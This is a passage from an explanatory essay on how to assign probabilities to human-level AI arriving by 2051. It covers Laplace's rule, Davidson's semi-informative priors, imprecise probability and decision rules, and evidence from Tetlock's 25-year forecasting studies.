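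Those who prefer to express uncertainty in words answer that numbers suggest knowledge nobody has. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. This can be tested, because if conviction is the only difference, rounding 60% and 70% to the same figure should not make forecasts less accurate.

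Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran that test on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories and rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for example, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. For each question, they then compared Brier scores, which rise as accuracy falls, before and after the rounding.

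| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Rise with 7 categories: mean (median) | Rise with 3 categories: mean (median) | Rise with 2 categories: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
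| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The three categories correspond roughly to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and the two categories to phrases such as "we judge that". Using either set made even the weakest group less accurate. Using seven categories, about as many as American intelligence agencies use, reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. Lowenthal's doubt about six and seven in ten is therefore fairly sound for an average forecaster, though not for the best ones. Friedman and colleagues found that a superforecaster could, on average, reliably use about 11 categories.

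The enormous means for superforecasters are percentages of very small scores, so the medians are a better guide to what happens on a typical question. For example, someone who gives 2% to an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to 25%, the middle of the lower half of the scale, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. Precision did not always help at the extremes. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities below about 14% or above 86%, rounding them towards the centre slightly improved the median score, as one would expect if these forecasters were overconfident.

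Education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests barely predicted who could use fine distinctions between probabilities. Practice and an hour's training in probability did predict it. This suggests that people can learn the skill, which is encouraging for anyone who wants experts to give numerical probabilities.

The study is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2051. Its forecasters looked 76 days ahead on average, and 25 years is about 120 times as long. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding reduced accuracy by similar amounts for shorter-range and longer-range forecasts, but all of these forecasts fell within the span of the tournament. They state that their data cannot describe forecasts over several years. Other evidence is needed to settle whether forecasts ten to twenty-five years ahead have any accuracy. The result does rebut the general claim that numerical probabilities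 for complicated, one-off political events are always arbitrary.

### Laplace's rule

Someone who accepts that a probability for AGI would be useful may still have no idea how to get one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to calculate a probability from almost no information. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past $N$ days. The sun has risen on 100% of those days, but three sunrises would hardly justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then $(N+1)/(N+2)$, or 80% after three.

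For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and so far every trial has failed. After $n$ failures, the rule makes the chance of failing again $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The chance of failing in all of the next $m$ years is a product in which most of the terms cancel:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} \times \frac{n+2}{n+3} \times \cdots \times \frac{n+m}{n+m+1} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

The probability of at least one success is what remains:

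$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Most historians date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 70 failed years by 2026, with 25 more until 2051, so the formula gives 25/96, or 26%. One could instead start in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and most of the field turned to the methods it uses today. That leaves only 14 failed years, and the formula gives 25/40, or about 63%.

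Both figures are based on the assumption that AGI had not arrived by late 2026. Anyone who thinks an existing system meets the definition should give a probability of 1.

The gap between 26% and 63% comes entirely from the choice of starting year. Trial length matters much less by now. With monthly trials, the two answers would be 26% and 64%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to repair this method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year how many people were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and that nobody had yet built AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should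 give to AGI being built by a certain year.

Davidson started with Laplace's rule. After 64 years without AGI by 2020, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which he thought much too high. Before any research has been done, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have believed that in 1956. Counting trials in months instead of years would raise the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI would have changed. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's own summary, compares the rule to guessing that a building finished a month ago will stand for about another month. We expect it to stand much longer because we know about other buildings.

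He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower probability of success in the first year, which he wrote as $1/N$. In the simplest version of his model, the probability of success within $m$ years, after $n$ failures, is

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Setting $N = 2$ gives Laplace's rule again. Carrying the formula forward to 2051, still assuming no AGI by 2026, gives these results:

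| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 26% | 63% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 28% |
| 1/100 | 13% | 18% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 7% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Someone who thought AGI was very difficult to begin with learns little from a few decades of failure, so it hardly matters when she starts counting. The chance of success in the first year now matters most. To choose it, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

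- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Successes are easier to remember than failures, and after allowing for this he arrived at a cautious estimate of 1/300. He gave this class the most weight.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counted only the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and inferred that the chance should be below 1/130.
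- **Other technologies that scientists are now pursuing.** If each of them had a high chance of success, the world should expect several transformations every decade. To avoid this, he suggested a limit of about 1/100.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solve an open one with a probability of about 1/170 in any year, but he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

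Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, which gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

A calendar year may be the wrong unit for a trial, since far more research now takes place in a year than in 1960. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers had ever done. The number of published AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, while the number of researchers in American science typically grew by about 4%, so these trials occurred more often than usual. His central estimate for 2036 rose to 8%. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system raised it to 15%, although that version used some assumptions from forecasts based on computing power.

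Finally, he averaged the versions. He gave 30% of the weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI would probably have arrived already. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. His central figure for 2051 would have to lie between 8% and 20%.

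When Davidson produced these results, the largest training run he knew of had cost about $4.6 million. He also never meant them to be a complete forecast, and deliberately left out how capable AI systems were and how quickly they were improving. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because systems then were so far from AGI. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks later systems are close to AGI could consider the figures too low.

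### Objections to the method

Three academics reviewed Davidson's work, and he published their comments alongside it. One suspected that ten clever people could easily think of relevant factors that Davidson had missed. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival to stop it from building AGI first. Davidson agreed that he had probably left out such unknowns and that his result was only one perspective. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. Stating assumptions clearly matters more than usual here because they largely determine the answer.

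A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide from the research organisation Epoch AI (2022), accepted one part of the model as a reasonable simplification but called another part useless, denying that there is any clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI or that it could have a sensible probability. AI research is also not a series of identical attempts. Davidson answered that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI might take, and that one can judge the spread directly. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these models, AGI was much less likely in the early years, but after a few decades its yearly probability was within a factor of two of that in his main model.

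The most obvious complaint is that the starting point is arbitrary. Someone could count from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since farming began. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this cuts Davidson's figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. But he rejected that calculation because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the computer age. When he weighted each year by the amount of technological progress in it, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the figure rose to 3.1%. Arguments can therefore narrow the choice of starting point, even if they can't settle it.

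What remains can be averaged. Suppose a forecaster using Laplace's rule cannot decide between 1956 and 2012 and gives them equal weight. The average of 26% and 63% is about 44%. She can show that this is better than picking one of the two at random:

| Forecast | Brier score if AGI arrives by 2051 | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 63% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Mean score of the two forecasts | 0.34 | 0.23 |
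| Their average, 44% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

When two forecasts differ, their average gets a better Brier score than the mean of their separate scores, whatever happens. This is because the Brier score squares the errors and so penalises large ones heavily.

But then the choice of weights is arbitrary too. If the forecaster follows Davidson, she reduces the weight of whichever version gave the failures so far a lower probability. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule gave 70 failures in a row a probability of only 1/71, while counting from 2012 it gave 14 failures a probability of 1/15. Equal starting weights therefore become roughly 17% for 1956 and 83% for 2012, and the average rises to 56%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, both ways of averaging give about 7%, so her answer still depends mainly on how hard she thought AGI would be before anyone had tried.

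Davidson argues that using a few imperfect reference classes as well as one can is better than using none. If the forecaster writes down 1956, 1/300 and 6%, a critic can say which input is wrong and calculate how much it changes the result. Evidence also reduces the effect of a bad starting figure. First-year chances of 1/2 and 1/300 in 1956 differ by a factor of 150. After 70 years without success, the chances for the following year are 1/72 and 1/370, which differ by a factor of about five.

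The reviewer who worried about missing factors also objected, more fundamentally, to using a single probability at all. You would give heads a 50% chance if you knew a coin was fair, and probably also if you knew nothing about how it was weighted, so the number does not show how much you know. A defender of single probabilities can reply that the difference appears as soon as you toss the coins. After ten heads in a row, you would still give the fair coin 50%, but by Laplace's rule you would give the other one 11/12. However, a government deciding this year whether to prepare for AGI has to act before most of the evidence arrives, and if it looks only at the 50%, it will treat a forecast based on good knowledge the same as one based on ignorance.

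## The case for ranges of probability

Knight's observer at the urn could reject 5% and 95% as the share of red balls but had no reason to prefer 55% to 60%. Supporters of imprecise probability think she should report a range that excludes only the values she has reason to reject. Ranges also distinguish a coin you know is fair from one whose weighting you know nothing about. If you must give a single number, heads gets 50% for both coins, but with ranges it gets exactly 50% for the first and a range around 50% for the second.

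In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton infers that they already think a probability can be too precise. That leaves open how much precision a given question allows. A commenter replied that 0.5 is also a single number, and that the extra digits mislead only because they suggest the forecast would hardly change with new information. This explains why the digits seem odd, but it does not help a forecaster who can find no reason to prefer 40% to 50%.

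### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known example comes from the American economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one marble at random, and you can choose between bets that pay £100.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
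| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Each time they take the bet whose chances they know. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. If the three colours have probabilities $r$, $b$ and $y$, someone who wants the best chance of winning prefers bet 1 to bet 2 only if $r > b$, and bet 4 to bet 3 only if $b + y > r + y$, which means $b > r$.

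The choices break one of Savage's rules for consistent choice, the sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow, and bets 3 and 4 both pay £100, so yellow gives no reason to prefer either bet in a pair. Without yellow, both pairs offer the same choice between red and blue. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, nevertheless considered the behaviour deliberate and orderly. In his account, people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not expect the worst.

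According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern is common in experiments but not universal, and some experiments have found it less often than the literature suggests. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein trace it to a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers you a bet often knows something you don't. If people suspect that the owner has stacked the urn against whichever bet they take, each choice is consistent with a single probability, and the example is poor evidence for ranges. A follower of Savage can also accept that people choose this way but call it a mistake.

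### Sets of credences

The usual model replaces one probability function with a set of them, which the philosopher Isaac Levi named a credal set. One can picture the set as a committee. Each member has a precise, coherent opinion about everything, and the forecaster holds only the views that all the members share. If $P$ is the set, the lower probability of a claim $X$ is the lowest figure that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest:

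$$\underline{P}(X) = \inf_{p \in P} p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \sup_{p \in P} p(X)$$

The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote the standard book on the subject in 1991, interpreted these numbers as betting prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the least she would accept for selling it. The trader who would buy a bet on AGI at 0.40 or less and sell it at 0.70 or more therefore has a lower probability of 0.40 and an upper probability of 0.70.

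A set contains more information than its ranges. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each have a range from 0 to 2/3, but every member of the committee gives the two colours a combined probability of exactly 2/3. Similarly, every member gives HLMI by 2051 at least as high a probability as HLMI by 2040, even if the ranges for the two dates overlap.

The range represents the lack of a definite credence, not a margin of error around one. Levi distinguished people whose evidence supports no definite credence from people who have one but cannot report it accurately. The philosopher Katie Steele has pointed out that only the lack of a definite credence can justify Ellsberg's choices, because someone who has one but cannot report it accurately should still choose as Savage's rules require.

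### A range for HLMI by 2051

A forecaster who puts the chance of HLMI by the end of 2051 between 20% and 80% needs a reason to exclude figures below 20% and above 80%.

For the lower end, she might start from Davidson's estimates, whose central figure for AGI by 2051 is between 8% and 20%. Those estimates are not based on what AI systems can do. So to stay below 20%, she would have to believe that today's systems provide almost no evidence about how far away HLMI is, and give little weight to the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median date was 2047.

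To set the upper end of her range, she might start from the models based on computing power, whose central estimates for AGI are in the 2030s. HLMI is a harder target because it includes physical work, and the surveyed researchers gave it about an even chance of existing by 2047. To go above 80%, she would have to trust one family of models over most of the people in the field and be confident that no war, ban or technical obstacle will delay HLMI past 2051.

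These arguments are much stronger against 2% and 98% than against 19% and 81%. Between the ends, she has reasons to go higher and reasons to go lower, but no settled way to weigh them.

### Choosing with a range

A range is sometimes enough to settle a decision. The £1 billion retraining scheme described earlier would save £10 billion if HLMI arrives by 2051. At a 20% probability it gains £1 billion on average, and at 80% it gains £7 billion, so every member of the committee would approve it. If the saving were only £2 billion, the scheme would lose £0.6 billion on average at 20% and gain £0.6 billion at 80%, so the committee would split.

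The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a cautious rule for such cases in 1989. For each option $a$, the person finds the lowest expected value that any credence in the set gives it, and she chooses the option for which this figure is highest:

$$\max_{a} \; \min_{p \in P} \; E_p[a]$$

Levi's rule is more permissive. It rules out an option only if no credence in the set makes that option the best available. The person may choose any remaining option, although Levi allowed for further tests based on her values.

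The two rules can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the forecaster can choose one of three prizes, all payable at the end of 2051, and values money equally in every future.

| Option | Expected value at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 if HLMI exists | £20 | £50 | £80 |
| £100 if HLMI does not exist | £80 | £50 | £20 |
| £40 for certain | £40 | £40 | £40 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule selects the certain £40, since either ticket could be worth as little as £20. Levi's rule forbids the £40 and permits either ticket, because at every credence at least one of the tickets is worth £50 or more. A third rule, maximality, drops an option only if a single other option beats it at every credence. It permits all three, since each ticket is worth less than £40 at one end of the range.

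Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also produces the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. It favours bet 1 over bet 2 because their lowest chances of winning are 1/3 and zero, and bet 4 over bet 3 because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3. The drawback of this caution is that only the least favourable credence affects a bet's value. If the forecaster took one pessimistic model more seriously and extended her range down to 10%, the HLMI ticket would lose half its value under the rule, even if she kept all her other credences.

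### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argued that no acceptable rule exists for acting on a range. He imagines offering someone two bets, one straight after the other, having told her about both in advance. His example is about rain, but the bets work equally well with HLMI by 2051:

- Bet A loses $10 if HLMI arrives by then and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if HLMI arrives by then and loses $10 if it does not.

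Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever happens, so Elga thinks no rational person would refuse both. A person with a single credence would never do so, because bet A is favourable below 60% and bet B is favourable above 40%. But for a person with a range from 20% to 80%, each bet has an expected value somewhere between −$5 and +$10. Levi's rule permits her to refuse both bets, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule requires her to refuse both if she applies it to each bet separately.

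Elga considers several ways to keep the forecaster from refusing both bets. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, but then she has an exact price for every bet, and a supporter of ranges has no reason left to object to exact probabilities. She could narrow her range to 60% to 80% after refusing bet A, which would make bet B attractive. But her refusal is not evidence about HLMI, just as putting on a raincoat is not evidence of rain. She could also plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers Sally the same gains and losses whether or not she was offered bet A first, so he does not see how refusing bet A could oblige her to accept bet B.

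A follower of Gilboa and Schmeidler can avoid the trap by looking ahead. If she takes bet A, adding bet B will turn a gamble that could be worth −$5 into a certain $5, so she will accept it. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B. She can see at the start that she is choosing between $5 and nothing, so she takes bet A.

Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, pointed out that some rules for imprecise probabilities do forbid refusing both bets. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made the same point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has conceded this in a correction. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argued that Elga's assumptions were too strong in any case and defended rules that merely permit a person to refuse both.

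Looking ahead helps a decision-maker only if she knows that the second bet is coming, and governments often don't. A ministry might decline to fund retraining because HLMI may not arrive, and a year later decline to expand ordinary professional courses because it may. Funding both could have been better than funding neither, whether or not HLMI arrives. This risk is a reason to assess policies together, but it does not supply the evidence needed for a precise probability.

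### When learning widens the range

New information can widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. The philosopher Roger White devised a coin puzzle to show how. In a version about AI, a friend at an AI company knows whether the company has an unreleased system that passed a certain test. You put the chance that it does between 20% and 80%. She paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true answer ("yes" or "no") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses it, and it lands with "yes" showing.

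Before the toss, you gave heads a 50% chance. Now you know that heads is showing if the company has the system, and tails if it doesn't, so your range for heads becomes 20% to 80%. If "no" had come up, heads would have meant that the company didn't have the system, and your range would have been the same.

White found this absurd. You knew beforehand that your range would widen whichever word you saw, so it seems you should have adopted the wide range already, even though the coin was fair. Dilation also undermines the idea that free information is worth having. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a ticket that pays £100 on heads is worth £50 before you look at the coin and £20 afterwards.

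The result is less strange when we consider the committee. Its members agreed about the coin but disagreed about the company, so they drew different conclusions from the word "yes", and none of them reasoned badly. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion count as rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not unique to ranges.

Dilation, in which new evidence widens a range of probabilities, could occur in AI forecasting. Suppose every credence in a forecaster's set puts HLMI by 2051 at 50%, and then a system trained with ten times the usual computing power does only slightly better on a set of tests. Credences based on the view that the tests measure progress well will fall, while those based on the view that the best systems were already close to the maximum score will stay at 50%. The range widens because of a disagreement about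 the tests that did not affect the forecast before. Width is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence someone has, since conflicting evidence can produce a wide range just as missing evidence can.

The widest range, from 0 to 100%, has the opposite problem, because ordinary evidence never narrows it. Suppose some result is four times as likely if HLMI is coming by 2051 as if it is not. Each committee member then multiplies her odds by four. A range from 20% to 80%, or odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, becomes 50% to 94%. But a credence of 0% stays at 0%, one of 100% stays at 100%, and the members in between still cover every other figure. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard gives this as one of her arguments against ever adopting the full range. Anyone who translates "no probability can be given" into 0 to 100% has the same difficulty. Walley's answer was that a forecaster can still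 learn from evidence if she starts with a slightly narrower range, so she has to exclude something at the start.

### Where the range should end

Critics ask why a range should stop at 20% and not 19%. If 50% was arbitrary, 20% and 80% look arbitrary too, and the forecaster has two numbers to defend instead of one. She could put a range around each end, but those ranges would also have ends. She could weight the probabilities in her range by how plausible they seem, but the weighted average would be a single probability, and if she acted on it she would no longer need the range.

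The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests making a model of belief only as complicated as its purpose requires. Someone calculating the tides has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus. A small error at one end of a probability range matters only to decisions with a break-even probability close to that end. The £1 billion retraining scheme, which could save £10 billion, breaks even at 10%, so it is worth funding whether the range starts at 15% or 20%. Someone using a single credence of 50% would also approve a scheme that breaks even at 45%, by a margin the evidence may not support. The range shows that the evidence has not settled whether that scheme is worth funding.

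Ranges are also harder to score. A forecaster who always says 0 to 100% can never be wrong, so a scoring rule has to penalise width, and someone has to decide by how much. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports her real credence. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule can be strictly proper if it scores imprecise probabilities with a single number. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) addresses this problem by adapting scoring rules to account for every distribution in the forecaster's set.

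### Ranges and the far future

Some recent work applies ranges to the very long-term effects of present actions. In a series of essays, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that altruists should use very wide ranges because there are so many possible consequences they have not thought of. *A note against the maximality rule*, a critical response, gives the example of a 45% to 65% chance that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. If reducing the risk is worth +1 and increasing it is worth −1, the expected value of a pause runs from −0.1 to +0.3. Under maximality, neither pausing nor continuing is then preferable to the other. DiGiovanni thinks the same is true of every choice faced by altruists who count everyone's interests equally, however distant in time.

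In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that a person who is clueless about some effects of a choice can set those aside and decide on the rest. They say this favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. They acknowledge that one of the method's two versions can favour an option that is worse than another whatever happens, and that both can produce circular rankings.

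Another response is to doubt that the range has sharp edges. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, and that maximality is not the only test of whether an action has a justification. Three quarters of the range from 45% to 65% favours a pause, and one might treat that as a reason to pause. But this amounts to weighting the credences, which leads back towards a single number.

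DiGiovanni's conclusion does not apply directly to the question of whether HLMI will exist by 2051. That question has only two possible answers, yes and no, while his ranges have to cover the value of everything that might follow from an action.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has a working system for reporting both a probability and how firm it is. It expresses likelihood in words with fixed meanings:

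| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale runs from very low to very high confidence. The panel's authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far the studies and experts agree. They can tell readers whether low confidence comes from weak evidence or from disagreement, which readers cannot learn from the width of a range. However, confidence levels have no numerical values, so a planner cannot use them directly in a calculation.

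The panel's 2021 report on the physical science uses these scales together. It found that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely cause 2°C to 5°C of long-run warming, with high confidence in the lower figure but only medium confidence in the upper one. If emissions were very high, it projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, with medium confidence. It could not rule out a rise approaching two metres (low confidence), because of "deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes".

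In the same format, a forecaster might call HLMI by 2051 "about as likely as not", with low confidence because the main forecasting methods disagree. If those methods later converged on 50% for good reasons, she could raise her confidence without changing the likelihood.

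## How well forecasts ten to twenty-five years ahead have done

Forecasts whose target dates have passed offer a test of the three views. If forecasts made ten to twenty-five years ahead have been no more accurate than guesses, there is little reason to trust 40% as the chance of AGI by 2051, or even a range from 20% to 80%. If some were accurate, how far to trust AI forecasts depends on which ones they were and how closely AI resembles their subjects.

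In 2015, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's early research declined toward chance five years out. Luke Muehlhauser re-examined those scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, and found a smaller drop than he had expected. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% at longer range, which mostly meant three to five years. The experts were not very accurate at either range, but their accuracy declined slowly. Nobody had yet checked accuracy at 25 years.

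### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock collected 25-year forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results. The 1988 group had 13 members, four of whom had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and 9 specialists in secession and border disputes.

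Both groups gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They judged whether each of 21 possible nuclear powers, from Pakistan to Sweden, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a verified test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea first did so in 2006. India was only on the 1988 list, while Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the outcome changed in 5 of the 42 nuclear questions over 25 years, or 12%. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23%. For example, part of Sudan seceded, and Russia's borders with Georgia and Ukraine changed.

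The table gives average Brier scores, which are lower for better forecasts. It also shows what two mechanical forecasters would have scored, one that always gives change a probability of zero and one that always gives the rate at which change occurred.

| Subject | Years ahead | Always "no change" | Always the true rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
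| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores got worse as forecasts extended further into the future, but at 25 years people still beat both mechanical forecasters. This result is more impressive than it looks because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the true rate of change.

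On nuclear weapons, specialists forecast clearly better than non-specialists. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that later happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. Both groups were well calibrated, so most of the specialists' advantage came from identifying the right countries. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

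Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. Over 25 years, specialists gave the changes that happened an average probability of 37%, and non-specialists gave them 41%. Both groups gave an average of 14% to changes that did not happen. As the forecasts extended further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues think the difference may arise because the engineering needed for a bomb follows from well-understood physics, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a border will move. They suggest that a handful of questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether its government believes the country's existence is under threat, might reproduce the specialists' forecasts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring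 themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away; North Korea tested a weapon nine years later.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can give a meaningful probability for political events 25 years ahead. Keynes listed the prospect of a European war among matters with no calculable probability, and the spread of nuclear weapons does not seem obviously easier to forecast.

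Tetlock and colleagues agree that their choice of questions favoured the forecasters. To give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success, they chose subjects in which the probability of change over 25 years was between 5% and 25%. They left out countries such as Iceland as too easy, and did not ask who would be president of the United States in 25 years because that would have been too hard. They also describe 1997 to 2022 as a placid period. Specialists still led on nuclear weapons when the researchers counted only the hard cases, whether those were the three countries that declared nuclear weapons, those three plus Iran, or a longer list that added Iraq, Syria and Libya.

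The study was also small and hurried. Long-range questions were a sideline in a larger project, and few people expected to find any skill at 25 years. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in multiples of 10% and round anything below 5% to zero, so 65% of their answers were zero. The nuclear result also depends on three countries, and Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India, so there were arguably only two independent events to predict.

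The scores also depend on which events happened to occur. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some near misses had gone the other way. If Iran had built a bomb, the nuclear specialists' lead would have grown slightly. The border specialists would still have had no lead if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had broken away. The use of a nuclear weapon in combat would have changed the results more. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of this happening within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because it didn't happen, but they would have scored worse than the non-specialists if it had. A good record over a quiet period is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust someone who dismisses a rare disaster.

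The mean of several people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 25 years. A more elaborate method, designed to combine the different things each person knows, did best at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse than the mean at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because most of the disagreement at 25 years is random error, which averaging removes. If that also holds for AI, the average of many forecasts for 2051 should be more accurate than a typical individual forecast, though averaging cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares.

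### How yearly chances add up

Anyone forecasting over 25 years has to work out how a risk accumulates. If an event has the same probability $p$ in every year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

The term $(1-p)^T$ is the chance that the event does not happen in $T$ years. If the annual chance is 1%, the chance of the event within 25 years is 22%, and if the annual chance is 3%, it is 53%.

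People often use shortcuts to turn a yearly risk into a 25-year risk. Some add up the yearly figures, which is roughly right for small risks. At 1% a year it gives 25% instead of 22%, but at 5% a year it gives an impossible 125% instead of 72%. Others stay too close to the yearly figure, as if a risk of 1% this year were still about 1% over a lifetime.

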